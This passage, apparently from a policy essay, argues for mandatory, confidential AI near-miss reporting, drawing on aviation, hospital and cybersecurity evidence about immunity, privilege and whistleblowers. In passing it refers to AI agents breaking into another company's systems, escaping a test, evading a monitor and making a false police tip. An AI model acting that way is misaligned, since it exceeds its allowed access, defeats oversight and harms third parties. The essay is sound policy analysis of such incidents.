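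AI has no counterpart to the NTSB, and this may be the biggest difference. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI let them. According to Mission Local, they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problem. By contrast, much of the NTSB's report on the Washington collision covers what the FAA had known and why it had not acted. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's logs, so the state would have to rely largely on the company's own account.

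## Why near misses go unreported, and who should see the reports

An AI developer that reports a near miss risks lawsuits, penalties and bad publicity that it might never face if it stayed silent.

Suppose that reporting an event costs an operator *C*. If the operator stays silent and someone later exposes the event, it pays *D*, which is larger because it also has to answer for the silence. If the probability of exposure is *q*, silence costs *qD* on average. An operator that cares only about its own costs will therefore report when

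*C* < *qD*

With *C* = 2 and *D* = 10, the operator reports only if *q* is above 0.2. A *safe harbour* is a legal promise to reduce or waive the penalty for a report made in good faith. If it halves *C*, the threshold falls to 0.1.

That would persuade an operator who puts the chance of exposure at 15%, but not one who puts it at 1%. For near misses, *q* is often very low, because nobody was harmed and outsiders may not have noticed anything. At 1%, *C* would have to fall below 0.1 or *D* would have to rise above 200. But raising *D* also gives operators a reason to keep fewer records, which lowers *q*.

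The model leaves out a lot. The person who decides whether to report is often a nurse or an engineer, who may fear losing their job even when the employer would gain from the report. Many people report out of habit or conscience without weighing the consequences. The model also leaves out the benefit to others. If a report were worth 0.5 to each of 20 other operators, its total value to them would be 10, five times the burden on the reporter. This benefit to others is probably the best argument for making reports compulsory. Finally, the model applies only when someone has recognised the event as reportable, which hospital staff often do not.

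### What hospitals miss

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services identified harm to a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, then asked their hospitals for the incident reports. The resulting report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the reporting systems had captured 14% of the harm events. Hospital administrators said staff had not considered another 61% reportable. Staff usually reported events like the remaining 25% but had not reported these.

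If the administrators were right, fear explains only a minority of the missing reports. Even if immunity had produced every report in the 25%, the share of events captured would have risen only to 39%. A clear list of reportable events, which HHS OIG recommended, might have done more. But administrators may have overstated the confusion about what to report, since confusion is easier to admit than fear.

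The inspector general repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that of 266 harm events, hospitals missed 49% and captured 35%, and the rest were unclear. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it also counts events that hospitals found in other ways. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

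Hospitals often failed to report patient harm even when the law required it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, but reported only five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The reporting rate was higher for events that had to be reported (33% versus 9%), but the numbers are small and those events were probably more serious, so the legal duty may not explain the whole difference.

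All these figures concern patients who came to harm. Hospitals probably overlook a larger share of near misses, which leave fewer traces in a patient's record.

### What deters people from reporting

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called *discovery*. Two legal protections keep some documents private. *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and *work-product immunity* covers material prepared because a lawsuit is likely. Companies therefore often have outside lawyers hire the technical investigators after a cyberattack, hoping to keep the findings private.

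Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people involved in cybersecurity investigations, including 23 lawyers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). None of the lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in less than 5% of cases. One lawyer used to get written reports about three-quarters of the time, but got them at most a quarter of the time after a 2020 ruling involving the bank Capital One cast doubt on whether such reports would stay private.

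The lawyers also influenced which events were documented. Several were unlikely to ask for a report if the company's security had been extremely poor, and a report was more likely if it had been good. The cases people could learn the most from are therefore the least likely to have a report. Some lawyers also avoided written recommendations, because a company that ignored one would look worse in court.

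Interviews cannot show how common these practices are across all companies. But the incentive to avoid writing things down is probably getting stronger. *Privilege Under Pressure*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says recent federal rulings have made it harder to keep breach documents private. An AI developer whose agent has broken into another company's computers has much the same incentive.

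Penalties can discourage or encourage reporting. A fine for the event raises *C*, but a fine for hiding it raises *D*, as the loss of its permits did for Cruise. Punishing individuals seems especially damaging. FlightGlobal reports that Dutch air traffic controllers filed half as many incident reports after the authorities prosecuted three of them in 2000 over a runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

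Reputation matters more when a company is about to sell shares. Hoefer points out that a candid AI incident report can show what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as a safety researcher. In October 2026, Anthropic both filed for a public share sale and disclosed the false police tip, so the planned sale did not prevent that disclosure. Selling shares also makes concealment riskier, because investors can sue a company that misled them.

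The effect of competition on reporting is harder to assess. A developer that searches its transcripts thoroughly may look worse than a competitor that hardly searches, but there is little direct evidence of how many reports this prevents.

Secrecy rules can stop people from disclosing what happened. Military secrecy kept the false missile display of May 1980 from the public for more than 30 years. At AI companies, contracts can also restrict disclosure. Senator Chuck Grassley's office says that companies' alleged use of restrictive nondisclosure and severance agreements deters staff from going to the federal government (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

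Managers can discourage reports without a formal rule. According to Dekker and Laursen, the consensus is that people report less when they fear retribution from superiors, others in the organisation or an outside agency. Other Soviet officers learned a similar lesson when Petrov was reprimanded over his logbook.

Even staff who aren't afraid to report may not do so, because filing takes effort and they may doubt that it will achieve anything. Of the 48 captured harm events for which HHS OIG had enough information to tell what the hospitals did next, the hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. A busy nurse could reasonably conclude that a report will probably change nothing. Faster forms would help, and so would telling staff what happened to their last report.

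### Places that changed their rules

The most useful evidence on what increases reporting comes from Denmark, because its rules changed in both directions within a few years. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), written by a director at the Danish aviation regulator, describes the changes. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. In 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law that made reporting compulsory and confidential, and largely protected reporters from punishment.

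| Place and year | Change | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1997 | Regulator had to reveal the contents of reports | By 1998, half the 1996 number |
| Netherlands, 2000 | Authorities prosecuted three controllers | Controllers' reports halved |
| Denmark, 2001 | Compulsory, confidential reports with immunity | Flight reports rose by more than 75% |
| Florida, 2004 | Patients gained access to hospitals' records of harm | Said to have declined; no count |

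The 75% figure comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO. At least part of the rise was probably a recovery from the earlier fall. If the number of reports stayed at its 1998 level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought it back to only about 88% of the 1996 level, though the two sources may not count exactly the same reports. The law also changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from immunity and how much from the duty to report.

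Dekker and Laursen write that every reporting system that became confidential received many more reports, and that reports fell sharply where courts threatened to expose them. One of the studies they cite is by Nørbjerg, an official in Danish air traffic control, so their evidence is less independent than it looks.

The Florida evidence is the weakest of the four cases, though all four support the same conclusion. In *The Unintended Consequences of Florida Medical Liability Legislation* (Barach, 2005), a Miami doctor describes hospitals that stopped their meetings about patient deaths or used fictitious data in them. He calls some of this evidence anecdotal, and he strongly opposed the change in the law.

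Denmark has some evidence that more reports made flying safer, though they do not necessarily do so. The early reports showed many runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. Analysts found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The regulator began a campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 3,617 of 2002, so the fall was probably not caused by a general loss of interest in reporting.

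### Immunity, privilege and other remedies

Immunity and legal privilege lower the cost of reporting. They differ in what they protect.

| Protection | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation law | No prosecution or discipline based on the report | Report within 72 hours; no protection for accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse |
| US aviation, through NASA | No fine or licence suspension | Report within ten days; inadvertent violations only; no accidents or crimes |
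| US Patient Safety Act of 2005 | Courts and regulators cannot obtain the hospital's analysis | Original records remain available; exception for evidence of a crime |

The Danish law lowers *C* and also raises *D*, because a person who fails to report can be fined (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024). Pilots and controllers must also report events that the other side caused. A controller who lets two aircraft get too close must expect the pilots to report it, and keeps immunity only by reporting it too. This duty raises *q* without an inspector, but only when someone else saw the event.

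Under the Patient Safety Act, hospitals can send reports to a *patient safety organization*, a confidential body that analyses events from several hospitals. The United States Code's *Patient Safety Improvement* (2011) bars anyone from using a subpoena, discovery or a freedom of information request to obtain material that a hospital prepares for such a body and sends to it. But a hospital cannot hide an existing document by sending the organization a copy. If an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, for example, the patient's lawyer can still get the medical record and the pump's log, but not the hospital's discussion of why a nurse misread the screen.

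A judge can release protected material for a criminal case after finding, in a private review, that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The law also forbids hospitals from punishing staff who report in good faith. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals identifiable material can be fined up to $10,000 each time.

Patient safety organizations have had mixed results. In a survey by HHS OIG, over half of general hospitals worked with one, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent events, though this was their opinion rather than a measured fall in harm. Nearly all the hospitals that had not joined considered the programme redundant. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* later concluded that the programme had fallen short nationally, partly because hospitals define harm differently and some still doubt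 the legal protection.

They have some reason to doubt that the privilege will hold up in court. According to Internet Law Commentary's *Charles v. Southern Baptist*, Florida's highest court held that the federal Act does not override patients' right to see incident records. The judges disliked that a hospital could make a report secret by choosing where to file it. A privilege lowers *C* only to the extent that people expect courts to uphold it.

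Schwarcz and colleagues propose a similar privilege for investigations of cyberattacks, combined with a duty to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. This would suit AI incidents well because a developer could keep its engineers' frank discussion private but would have to hand over the transcript and network logs, which a victim needs most.

Whistleblower protection raises *q* by making it safer for employees to reveal what a company has kept quiet. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors from retaliation. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), they would need only to reasonably believe that they were reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

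Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, wants a stronger version but prefers the bill to the current mix of state laws. The bill would probably protect an engineer who revealed that managers had ignored an agent's escape from a test. It is less clear whether the bill would protect an engineer who revealed an escape that the company had handled well but not published, unless the escape also exposed a security weakness. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful for exposing cover-ups than for reporting routine near misses.

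Victims can detect an incident without relying on anyone inside the company that caused it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before it knew who was responsible. But victims cannot detect a near miss that never leaves the developer's computers, so someone would have to check the logs.

If an auditor reviewed a random 2% of a developer's test records, each recorded event would have a 2% chance of exposure. With *C* = 2, a selfish developer would then report an event only if *D* exceeded 100. A high penalty for concealment can make up for a small audit, but only if the law also requires developers to keep the records.

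### Whether immunity protects negligence

Patients and passengers can fairly object that immunity lets careless people escape punishment by filing a report. A hospital might start filing one after each mistake just to protect itself, without changing anything.

The usual limits on immunity answer much of this. The Danish and American aviation rules exclude accidents, partly for fairness but also because investigators will learn about a crash anyway, so waiving the penalty would gain them little information. When a near miss would otherwise have gone undiscovered, the authorities give up a punishment they would probably never have imposed. They therefore lose least by granting immunity when *q* is low, which is also when a regulator most needs the report.

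A Danish controller who is immune from punishment can still be retrained or removed from the job for lacking the necessary skill, as long as the purpose is safety and not discipline. Reporters also can't be sure in advance whether their actions will be judged grossly negligent. According to SKYbrary, gross negligence is extremely rare in aviation, which makes this uncertainty easier to accept.

The objection is stronger when the reporter is a company, because a developer can save money by skipping safeguards, whereas a pilot rarely gains from misreading a clearance. A safe harbour like the one GovAI suggests should reduce the penalty for an honest early report, but the developer should still have to repair the fault, warn victims and compensate them. The safe harbour should also lapse if the same fault recurs because the developer did not fix it.

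### What each audience learns

If only the operator sees a report, its staff, who have the best access to the logs and the people involved, can discuss the event frankly and repair the fault quickly. But other operators with the same equipment learn nothing, and managers can quietly drop an awkward question, as happened with the advice from Davis-Besse.

A confidential body can compare events from many operators and find patterns that none of them could see alone. People who fear punishment are also likely to report more to it. But as with INPO, outsiders cannot check whether members follow the body's advice, and the body usually cannot order them to. It also needs reports that use the same definitions, and the patient safety organizations often did not get them.

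A regulator can demand more evidence, compare companies and order repairs. But companies may report less candidly to a regulator, especially if the same office receives the reports and imposes the fines. Separating the staff who analyse near misses from those who punish violations would encourage candour if companies trusted the separation. A regulator can also fail to use the information it receives, as the FAA did with its radar data.

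Publishing reports lets victims, customers, independent researchers and engineers at other companies read them, and each group may notice different things. Publication can also reach people no official list would include and prompt other companies to check their own records, as OpenAI's announcement did with Anthropic. But it can expose private information about patients or users, and details that somebody could misuse.

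These audiences do not all need the same document. A regulator could receive the full transcript within days, and the public could get a shorter account once the developer has fixed the security flaw.

People disagree mainly about whether reporting of AI near misses should be compulsory. Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wants it to be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, modelled on aviation. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would also create a voluntary AI reporting system. But Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Denmark made aviation reports compulsory, and its system is a model of confidentiality. A voluntary channel makes sense for individual employees, but a company has too little reason to use one when nobody else knows about the near miss.

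### The case against publication

One argument against publishing reports is that attackers can learn from them. This is a good reason to withhold a working password, or the exact method an agent used to avoid a monitor, until the affected companies have fixed their systems. It is a weaker reason to hide the whole event, because other operators may have the same fault and an attacker may already know about it. Hugging Face published a technical timeline 11 days after it disclosed the intrusion. Operators can also send urgent details through a restricted channel, such as the clearinghouse for AI-discovered security flaws that the White House announced in July 2026.

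Reports of near misses could also alarm people needlessly. A newspaper could turn 20,000 blocked attempts into a frightening headline without mentioning how many tasks agents completed safely. Publishing the number of tasks and explaining what stopped each kind of event would reduce that risk. Experiments by Dillon and Tinsley suggest the opposite reaction is at least as likely, since people often felt safer after learning of a near miss. Secrecy can also make the eventual reaction worse, as with the Philadelphia police and Claude's false tip.

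The argument about candour has the most evidence, especially the fall in Danish reports after 1997. But since the 2001 law, the Danish regulator has published anonymised annual reports, adding analysis and its response to the problems from 2004, and reporting has stayed at roughly the same level. US nuclear plants also keep filing reports that name the plant and appear on a public website, though the law requires them to. People seem to fear personal exposure more than publicity about the event.

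For AI developers, this suggests protecting employees' names and frank analysis while publishing the company's name and the facts of the event. Removing the company's name would give it little protection anyway, because there are so few frontier developers.
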